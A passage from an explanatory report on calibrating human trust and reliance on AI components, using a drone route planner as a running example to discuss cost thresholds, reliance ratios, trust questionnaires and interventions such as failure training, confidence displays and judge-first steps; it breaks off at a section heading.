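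A person and a model may each be calibrated, but for different groups of cases. An operator might group segments by wind while the planner groups them by terrain. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a system combining the two predictions can stay calibrated for the model's groups but, under fairly ordinary conditions, not for the person's, because it receives the person's answer without the grouping behind it. It therefore gives the same probability to two cases with the same human answer and model confidence, even if the person's grouping would have shown one to be riskier. In their simulations, the combined prediction had an ECE of 0 for the model's groups. For the person's groups, the ECE was 0.09 when the two predictors had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was independent. The theory assumes that the person's judgements are calibrated within the person's own groups,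 which an integrator would have to check.

One remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, even where groups overlap. For example, if a model predicts when its own statements are false and medicine is one of the groups, its scores should be accurate on average for medical questions, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and each must be large enough to measure. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that reliable predictions alone do not make a decision rule beneficial. That also depends on how people use the predictions and how harmful their mistakes are.

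### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that the component is right, C the cost of accepting a wrong output, and k the cost of checking. For the drone, checking means replanning by hand, which in this example always produces a good segment. Accepting costs (1 − p) × C on average, and checking costs k. The operator should therefore accept when

(1 − p) × C < k, which is the same as p > 1 − k/C.

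The drone's penalties are 20 units for a bad segment and 1 for replanning, so the threshold for relying on the planner is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. The planner's reliability is above that in calm air and well below it in gusts.

| Policy | Calculation | Average cost per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 10% × 20 | 2.0 |
| Always replan | 1 | 1.0 |
| Accept in calm air, replan in gusts | ⅔ × 2% × 20 + ⅓ × 1 | 0.6 |

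An operator who knew only the overall reliability of 90% would compare it with the threshold and replan every segment, at a cost of 1.0. In a calmer region, with gusts on one segment in ten, overall reliability would be 95.6%, and the same operator would accept every segment, including gusty ones that cost an average of 5.2 units each. A single reliability figure fails in both regions because it averages over gusty and calm segments, while the operator has to decide about each segment separately.

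The planner's confidence score helps somewhat. Accepting plans with 96% confidence and replanning those with 78% would cost 0.87 units per segment. But the operator would accept plans for some gusty segments, where the planner is right only 88% of the time, and replan calm ones, where it is right 96% of the time. Knowing the wind helps the operator more here than a confidence score with an ECE of 0.

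People also make mistakes when they work alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a more general threshold, which in this notation is a − k/C, where a is the chance that the person gets the task right alone. If hand-planned segments were good only 97% of the time, the threshold would fall to 92%. Gusts may make planning harder for the operator too, but accepting the planner's proposals in gusts would make sense only if the operator got fewer than 79% of those segments right by hand.

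p should be measured. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected payoff under their rule, calculated from the models' own confidence. With one type of model, on data about hospital deaths, the expected payoff rose by 0.066, but the actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise notes that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when confidence is poorly calibrated.

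Uncertainty matters most when reliability is close to the threshold. In gusts, the interval from 64% to 82% is far below the 95% threshold, so further testing would be very unlikely to change the decision. In calm air, the interval starts almost exactly at the threshold. If the engineers had reviewed only 100 calm segments and found 98 good, the interval would have started at 93%, and they could not have ruled out that replanning was the better choice. Estimating the rate of rare failures requires much larger samples.

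Brom and Weigang measured what happens when engineers ignore this uncertainty. For models that choose among options and give each a probability, they set confidence thresholds meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the decisions a model makes alone. Thresholds that merely met the target on the calibration sample broke the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that added a statistical safety margin kept it in all 190.

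### Test data unlike the field

These calculations assume that test cases resemble the cases in service, and a safety margin helps little when they differ. On newly collected items, even the methods with a margin broke the guarantee in two of Brom and Weigang's six cases. When they set a threshold for 95% accuracy using English text, the guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Ordinary typing errors also broke guarantees based on clean text.

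In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, Bench (2026) found a similar weakness in a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a wearable sensor. Recalibrating the model's confidence reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.087 to 0.059, but calibration worsened when Bench added random noise to the signals.

The US defence department's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The data must represent real operations and include new kinds of cases as well as familiar ones. For the drone, this would mean holding back flights from seasons and power lines that aren't in the training data, not just a random tenth of the flights collected for training.

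### Conditions the operator cannot observe

A separate figure for gusts helps only if the operator knows when the drone is in gusts. The air may be rough at the top of a pylon even when it is calm where the operator stands. Without information about the wind at the drone, the best policy is to replan everything, at 1.0 unit per segment. A perfect wind sensor would reduce this to 0.6, so a sensor can save at most 0.4 units per segment. If the sensor missed one gusty segment in five, the total would rise to 0.88 units per segment and most of that saving would be lost.

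Designers sometimes do not tell operators when a system detects that it is having difficulty. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was inattentive. According to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), the designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the car's vision system struggled to identify a possible threat. Without an alert, the driver could not respond to that difficulty.

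In the INCOSE issue, Singh and Szajnfarber point out that users may not notice gradual drift away from the training data and that methods for detecting it are still immature.

The operator may also have information that the system lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues examined automatic rules that assign each case to either the person or the model. If the person uses information unavailable to the rule, the rule will generally misassign some cases, unless that information never changes whether the person or the model is more likely to be right. This is a reason to let the drone operator override an automatic assignment after seeing a storm approach.

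### Costs on which people disagree

The threshold also depends on costs, which people may not agree on. Bench used a deliberately simple cost model to calculate thresholds for sending a patient for further diagnosis. When the assumed yearly risk of stroke after a missed diagnosis rose from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold fell from 38% to 22%. A patient with a predicted 30% chance of atrial fibrillation would therefore get further tests under the higher assumption but not the lower one.

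The drone company, its insurer and the landowners below might disagree about how bad a bad segment is, but they may not need to settle the exact figure. Accepting a segment in calm air is the better choice as long as a bad segment is less than 50 times as bad as replanning, and replanning in gusts is better as long as a bad segment is more than about 4 times as bad. People whose estimates fall within that range can agree on the same policy. If the insurer puts the figure at 60 times, the threshold rises above 98% and the operator should replan every segment.

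Some harms do not belong in this calculation because the company will not accept them to save any amount of an operator's time. The minimum distance from a live conductor therefore stays a limit, however reliable the planner is.

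## Measuring trust and reliance

Once engineers know that the drone's planner is right 98% of the time in calm air and 74% in gusts, they still need to find out whether operators trust and rely on it accordingly. They can ask operators what they think of the planner, record what they do with its proposals, or take physical measurements, such as where they look. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework.

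### Questionnaires

The best-known trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, usually called the Jian scale. People rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive" from 1 to 7. Their trust score is the average rating, after the ratings of negative statements are reversed. Researchers usually give the questionnaire at the end of a task, because answering 12 questions during it would interrupt the work.

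The scale predates most of the AI systems it is now applied to, and Aeschbach, von Felten and colleagues (2024) object that researchers often have to use questionnaires that have not been validated for AI. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports such a validation. In each of two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car, and rated it. Scores were higher when the description showed a system that performed well or acted with integrity. Together with a few other variables, the scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's stated willingness to use the system. The scale therefore responds to differences that should affect trust, but the participants only read about the systems and never had to rely on one.

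Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the survey tends to produce favourable ratings. A high score therefore means little by itself, and comparing scores between conditions or between versions of a component is safer.

US defence testers also have a shorter scale, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Four of its nine statements cover how well people understand the system, and five cover how well it performs. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, recommend it for any person using any system. Scoring the two parts separately can be informative. For example, the *Royal Majesty*'s officers would probably have rated their navigation system's performance highly, however well they thought they understood it. But understanding a system is different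 from trusting it, and Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, warn that questionnaires that mix the two may not measure trust directly.

General statements can also miss what matters in a particular job. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues) describes a survey written specifically for AI-enabled weapons, as part of research with more than 80 soldiers in table-top, simulated and live exercises. Researchers cannot compare scores from such a survey with those from other systems.

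A single score at the end of a task also hides how trust changed along the way. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust after each of 40 memory trials. Their ratings depended partly on the trial's outcome and partly on whether the automated aid was right. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) advise testers to use short surveys during a task and longer ones before and after it, because people give worse answers when asked too many questions.

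None of these scales uses the same unit as the component's reliability. If operators rate the planner 5.5 out of 7 in calm air and 4.5 in gusts, their trust has moved in the right direction, but nobody can tell from the ratings whether it has moved far enough. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to estimate the AI's chance of being right. The drone company could ask operators how many of the next 100 segments the planner will get right in gusts, and compare their answers directly with 74%.

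### Recording what operators do

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the component's output. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person switched to its answer. To measure it, testers have to ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice.

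For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If an operator would fly a segment at 10 metres per second, the planner proposes 6, and the operator settles on 7, the weight is 3/4.

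Testers can record checking and disengagement without asking operators for a first answer, by logging each time an operator opens the wind data before deciding or switches the planner off. But the same behaviour can have different causes. The pilots who took over from the self-taxiing aircraft out of impatience would look distrustful in such a log. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers would look careful because they plotted hourly, although their plotting could not have revealed the error. A useful log of checks therefore includes only those that could have exposed a mistake.

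### The two reliance ratios

Agreement and switching show how much people rely on a component but not whether they rely on it at the right times. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios to measure the latter. They are calculated from a task in which a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again.

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
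- Relative self-reliance looks at cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person held firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

Suppose the drone company tests an operator in a simulator on 200 segments, each with one good route and one bad one. The operator picks a route, sees the planner's choice and picks again. The operator's first choice differs from the planner's on 60 segments. The planner is right on 40 of these, and the operator switches on 28 of the 40, so relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70. The operator is right on the other 20 and keeps the original choice on 8 of them, so relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. On the remaining 140 segments, the two agree at first, and the operator keeps that choice. Both are right on 130 and wrong on 10.

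The table compares this operator, A, with a second operator, B, who starts with the same answers.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the planner is right | 28 of 40 (0.70) | 36 of 40 (0.90) |
| Holds firm when the planner is wrong | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 16 of 20 (0.80) |
| Final choice agrees with the planner | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Final choice is right | 166 of 200 (83%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |

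Both operators agree with the planner 90% of the time and switch to its answer in 40 of the 60 disagreements. These figures are the same for both, but A gives up a correct answer in 12 cases out of 20 and B in only 4. The planner alone would have been right on 170 segments (85%), and either operator alone on 150 (75%). Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. B meets that standard, but A would have done better by accepting every proposal.

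Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half used an older definition that includes these cases and counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that definition, A over-relies in 22 of the planner's 30 errors (73%), compared with 12 of 20 (60%) by Schemmer and colleagues' definition. A would have made the mistakes in the ten extra cases anyway. The company should still count them because they produce bad segments, but teaching A to resist bad advice would not prevent them.

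Published results show why the two ratios should be reported separately. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who received plain advice had a relative AI reliance of 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of 0.72, so they were much better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by contrast, people overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples were better at switching to correct advice than people who saw which features had influenced the AI, but worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no examples. An agreement score would show only that the people who saw examples followed the AI more.

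Good components seldom make mistakes, so relative self-reliance is hard to measure precisely. With 20 cases, the 95% interval around operator A's score of 0.40 runs from 0.19 to 0.64. In calm air the planner is wrong once in 50 segments, so the company would need about 1,000 ordinary segments to collect 20 errors. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by choosing cases so that half the advice was wrong, although their AI was normally right 86% of the time. Planting errors makes a test much shorter, but operators who notice them may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

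Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. In service, the drone operator sees the planner's proposal without first having to choose a route. Someone who has already chosen may think harder about the advice, or stubbornly defend the first answer. Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure, and 20 of the 22 tested people without relevant expertise. The ratios are therefore most useful for comparing operators or versions of a component under the same test, and less reliable for predicting behaviour in service.

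### Gaze and workload

Physical measurements can track an operator continuously without interrupting the work. The best-known attempt to measure trust this way in flight came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme developed AI to fly a fighter in a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider mission. Before its AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, researchers measured pilots' trust in AI during flights in L-29 jet trainers.

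Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report live flights with nine pilots and nine combat scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's aircraft in a dogfight, while the pilot carried out a separate mission-management task and monitored the agent. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, workload and performance on the mission task, and derived three indicators of trust:

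- Disengagement recorded when pilots took control away from the agent.
- The cross-check ratio compared how much pilots looked up to check on the agent with how much they attended to their own task.
- Mental workload came from measurements during the flight, so the researchers did not have to wait for the pilots' own accounts afterwards.

A pilot who trusts the agent should leave it engaged and check on it less. But the researchers acknowledged that measured trust "still needs to be categorized as appropriate trust, overtrust, or undertrust". A pilot who rarely checks on the agent may be right to do so while it is flying well, but may be in great danger a few seconds later. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how trustworthy the agent was at each moment. The researchers also validated the indicators against conventional trust questionnaires, so any weaknesses in the questionnaires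 affect the indicators to some extent.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator from which they commanded four uncrewed aircraft. Everyone wore a wrist sensor, but wireless interference from the simulator's metal shell and mistakes in the procedure left usable heart data only for the pilots. Their heart rates differed significantly between ordinary flying and the moments around reports of whether they had identified a target correctly. But the difference was 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, while individual readings typically varied by nearly 0.3, so it was too small to show whether a particular pilot trusted the system at a particular moment.

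In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes to measure workload in a laboratory experiment on reliance. Even if workload indicates little about trust, it is worth measuring because it can explain why an operator stopped checking. A simple workload rating after each session may be enough.

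### Where trust and reliance come apart

Stated trust only partly predicts reliance, so an integrator needs other measures besides a questionnaire. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who said they were less willing to rely on the AI also looked at the underlying evidence more often, which suggests that checking reflects some doubt.

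Reliance can also change when trust does not. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's judgement, relative AI reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.39, a result on the border of statistical significance. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so measuring only trust would have missed the difference in reliance.

The timing of trust measurements also matters. Scielzo and Lin asked people to rate their trust from 1 to 5 during each mission, on a tablet that blinked if they had not answered for 45 seconds. Ratings averaged 3.8 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.4 in missions with mostly bad ones, so people noticed the difference. Yet the ratings did not correlate significantly with how often people followed the recommendations. Scores on a longer questionnaire given after each mission did correlate significantly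 with how often they followed them, at 0.48.

In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students while they compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help, because they feared looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it often, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. The researchers concluded that trust depends on perceived competence, while reliance depends on convenience and fear of being judged. The study used eight students' descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show how common this pattern is or how much they actually relied on either source. It does show how trust and reliance can differ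 without any mistake about the AI's competence.

Wisniewski and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that people compare what they expect with the AI to what they expect without it. A driver may trust a navigation system yet keep to the usual route. People whose trust in the AI is accurate can therefore still choose wrongly if they misjudge how well they would do without it. With the figures in the drone example, accepting the planner's proposals in gusts makes sense only for an operator who gets fewer than 79% of those segments right by hand. An operator who knows that the planner is right 74% of the time in gusts, but wrongly puts their own success rate at 70%, will accept the proposals. That is a mistake if their actual rate is above 79%, but a trust questionnaire would not reveal it, because their trust in the planner is perfectly calibrated.

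### Whether trust is the right target

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They want researchers to measure directly whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The evidence so far supports their conclusion about ratings, even for carefully validated questionnaires.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a broader objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker followed correct advice but may have asked the wrong question. Waiting, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might have been better than taking either path.

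Benk and Sokol distinguish "small-world" decisions, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from "large-world" decisions, in which even the goals may be unclear. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. Large-world decisions often have none of these, and the AI may even change what its user wants. For such decisions, Benk and Sokol would examine how people frame the problem and choose a strategy, as well as whether they accept a recommendation.

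This objection applies to the reliance ratios as much as to trust questionnaires, because the ratios also need a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis recognise this difficulty for generative AI, whose outputs often have no single right answer. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Choosing between two routes for a drone is a fairly well-defined problem, since reviewers can later say whether a segment was good. Deciding whether to fly before a storm is less well defined, and a score for accepting segments would not reveal that the operator had never considered postponing the flight.

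Accidents are part of the case for continuing to measure trust. Razin and Alexander cite the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The system also intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that campaign, so its record against missiles gave little warning of these errors. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop both engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system without questioning it. Razin and Alexander argue that studying and calibrating that trust might have prevented such a failure.

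That may be true, but a direct test of reliance would probably have exposed the problem more clearly. Testers could have shown operators friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled as missiles and counted how many engagements they stopped. A trust questionnaire would have helped to explain the result by separating operators who thought the system never failed from those who had doubts but no time to check. The two groups need different help. Testers can also ask about trust in a new version before anyone has used it, when there is no behaviour to count. Reliance and performance should therefore determine whether an integration is good enough, while trust ratings help to find out why it fails and where it may fail next.

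### A minimum set of measures

The drone company could manage with five measures, keeping separate results for each wind condition and each version of the planner:

1. The share of segments that turn out to be good, compared with what the operator and the planner each achieve alone.
2. Both reliance ratios, with the number of cases behind them, from simulator sessions that include planted errors. The company should also count the errors that operator and planner share.
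3. A log of every acceptance, replanned segment and disengagement in service, including whether the operator looked at the wind data first and a brief reason for each disengagement.
4. The operator's estimate, before a shift and after each update, of how many of the next 100 segments the planner will get right in calm air and in gusts.
5. A short workload rating at the end of each session.

Gaze tracking is worth adding only where operators check mainly by looking, as the L-29 pilots did. For the drone, the fourth measure takes almost no effort and can reveal a problem early. An operator who answers 97 for calm air and 90 for gusts has noticed that wind matters but still greatly overestimates the planner in gusts.

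## Bringing an operator's trust into line with the component's reliability

A drone operator may expect the planner to get 90 of the next 100 gusty segments right when its record is 74 in 100. The company can try to correct that expectation before the operator starts work, at each decision, or with prompts during the shift. Researchers tested all three kinds of method in 2025 and 2026. Some helped, many changed little, and a few made people check less.

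### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

People working with the AI did better than either did alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its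 answers. The likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

Most of that AI was not generative. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of only generative AI, which AI agents update as new papers appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the October 2026 results, from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and more capable AI has not closed that gap.

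Explanations are now associated with larger gains over people working alone. Giving people and AI different parts of the work is associated with better results on both measures. The experiments compared differ in many other ways, so the comparisons cannot show that either practice causes the improvement. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

Dividing the work does fit the drone example, where the cheapest policy was to accept the planner's segments in calm air and replan in gusts. An operator can follow that policy without judging each proposal. Where people do have to judge, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) attributes their gains to questioning the AI, looking for errors and relying on it to the right degree, rather than passively adopting its answers.

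### Training that shows failures

Operators can learn to recognise the cases a component tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides this training into four stages. Engineers sort a model's answers into right and wrong, describe what the wrong ones have in common, teach users to avoid the model in such cases, and test whether the teaching worked.

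Two numbers help decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

In the drone company's review of 300 segments, the planner made 30 errors, 26 of them in gusts. Gusts therefore have a coverage of 26/30, or 87%, and an error ratio of 26/74, or 0.35. Calm air has a coverage of 13% and an error ratio of 0.02. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 in their analysis, which would exclude gusts, but they stress that the cut-off should depend on the stakes. Given the drone's costs, replanning is worthwhile whenever the planner fails more than 5% of the time. The cut-off is therefore an error ratio of 5/95, or about 0.05, which is far below the ratio for gusts.

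In an earlier study, teaching people the weak points of GPT-3.5, an old language model, did not make them more accurate when they used it. Stringham and colleagues investigated why and found that the weak points existed, but automatic methods were inconsistent at finding them. The result also depended on how success was measured. In their own user study, people who had learned the failure patterns got better at anticipating when the model would fail, but the accuracy of people and model together did not improve. Someone can know that the model is probably wrong and still be unable to solve the problem. Anticipating a failure should help the drone operator more, because the operator can replan by hand.

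Better models may have fewer error patterns that operators can be taught to recognise. On one set of school mathematics problems, five groups of problems met the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 38% of its errors. Only one group met it for the stronger GPT-4o, accounting for 11% of the errors, so a user who had learned to recognise that group perfectly would still have been unprepared for most of the model's mistakes. Retraining can also fix an old weakness and create a new one, and operators may then keep avoiding cases the component now handles well.

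People may not work out the patterns for themselves. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI to produce diagrams, with errors planted in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failing at something easy might seem more worrying. If operators respond mainly to the number of failures, a training session full of failures will lower their trust in all conditions, including calm air. Training needs to show each failure with the condition that produced it, and to include failures and successes in roughly their real proportions.

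### Disclosing known limits

Telling operators about a component's limits takes much less effort than training them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how much such information helps. They asked 418 people in the UK to assess an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 cases, with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. For each case, participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

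In the introductions, one group saw no examples, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same skin could change the AI's answer a great deal.

Confident and unconfident examples had the same effect, almost none. Disclosing the limits changed people's ratings of individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples, though not consistently across measures. After the researchers allowed for differences between the groups, disclosure made no difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they did not have the correct diagnoses and so had little to learn from.

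In a study by Ventura and colleagues, the introduction and the cases participants saw both seem to have had small effects on their ratings. Each participant received one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings, and the introduction another 5%. The researchers conclude that the cases mattered far more than the introduction, since the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated the case ratings were and the introduction about 3%. But they measured calibration largely as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that set, so the sets would have differed in calibration even if everyone had given identical ratings.

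The participants also made no decisions with the AI's help, so the study did not test reliance. A disclosure that operators can act on may work better. For example, a drone operator could use "the planner is right 74% of the time in gusts, and nobody has tested it in freezing rain" to decide when to replan. A user who reads only that "small changes to an image can alter the result" cannot tell which results to doubt.

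### Confidence displays

A confidence display is meant to help the operator decide which outputs to check. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to correct for a consistently biased score if they get immediate feedback. A language model's answer contains many claims, so designers can show confidence for the whole answer or for its parts.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested ways of showing a language model's uncertainty on 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before answering.

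More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw a score for each reasoning step did not agree with the AI more often, but they checked less. For a given question, they had an estimated 32% chance of clicking a link, compared with 56% without the scores, and a 25% chance of searching the web, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group and did not differ significantly.

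Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step scores may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. People in that group did check more when the AI was wrong, which gives this some support. But they were no more accurate, and the scores came from the same model that had made the mistakes. When the model is overconfident, people can therefore end up relying on scores that miss an error instead of an outside check that would have caught it. The displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

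*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that, in simulated security work, the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts influenced whether analysts relied too much on an AI tool or stayed sceptical of it.

### Explanations and delegation

An explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer easier to spot. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. A line on the map showing the drone's closest approach to the conductor, in metres, would meet this condition because the operator can check it at a glance, whereas a paragraph on why the planner chose the route probably would not.

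In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied explanations among experts who wanted to win. They ran 24 matches of a trivia competition in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI agents. In fast rounds, each AI could buzz in and answer by itself unless its team had muted it, so teams had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the answer. In slower rounds, the team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

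Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which the researchers estimate scored more than they would have with their AIs active throughout. But teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. In 73% of cases they muted too late, often after the AI had already lost them points. In the other 18% they muted too early, by an average of about ten questions out of twenty. An operator who can only switch a component on or off will probably make similar mistakes, and Gor and colleagues recommend letting people switch it off by topic instead. For the drone, that would mean letting the operator switch the component off only for gusts.

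In the slower rounds, teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the AI's suggestions. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have been right only 78% of the time, so people and AI together did better than either alone. The writers designed the questions so that people and AI would struggle with different things, which made that easier to achieve than it would be in most jobs.

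Teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question. Confidence scores were much less useful, because when the team and the AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence worked about as well as tossing a coin. Coherent reasoning was a good predictor that an AI was correct, but players were drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Citing evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness and its appeal to players. These findings are all correlational, and the AIs that cited evidence may simply have been better.

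Agreement from an AI misled the teams most. When their first answer was wrong, the teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 3.9% of the time, but this rose to 64.5% when one of the two AIs repeated their wrong answer. An explanation that supports what the operator already believes can therefore do harm, even if it cites its evidence well. A second AI component is a useful check only if it tends to make different mistakes from the operator's.

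### Making the operator judge first

Another way to prevent blind acceptance is to withhold the component's output until the operator has committed to an answer. Researchers call this and similar steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions. Operators who have already answered can compare the AI's output with their own answer and see any disagreement.

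In single decisions, these steps have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have. However, people dislike them and tend to find the most effective versions the most frustrating. The steps can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. None of the three forcing steps tested reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations, and this was especially true among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

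In the slower rounds of Gor and colleagues' study, all teams answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and they kept 98% of their correct answers afterwards. A judge-first step should have this effect, but the study had no group that saw the suggestions straight away, so we can't tell how much the step contributed. Answering first also had a drawback for these teams, because it gave them an answer to defend when an AI happened to agree with it.

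For the drone, sketching a route before seeing the planner's would take the operator about as long as replanning, so a judge-first step on every segment would cancel the time the planner saves. The company could instead ask the operator to make a smaller judgement before the proposal appears, by recording whether the segment is in gusts. This takes a second and covers the fact the decision depends on.

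### Adapting to the operator's trust

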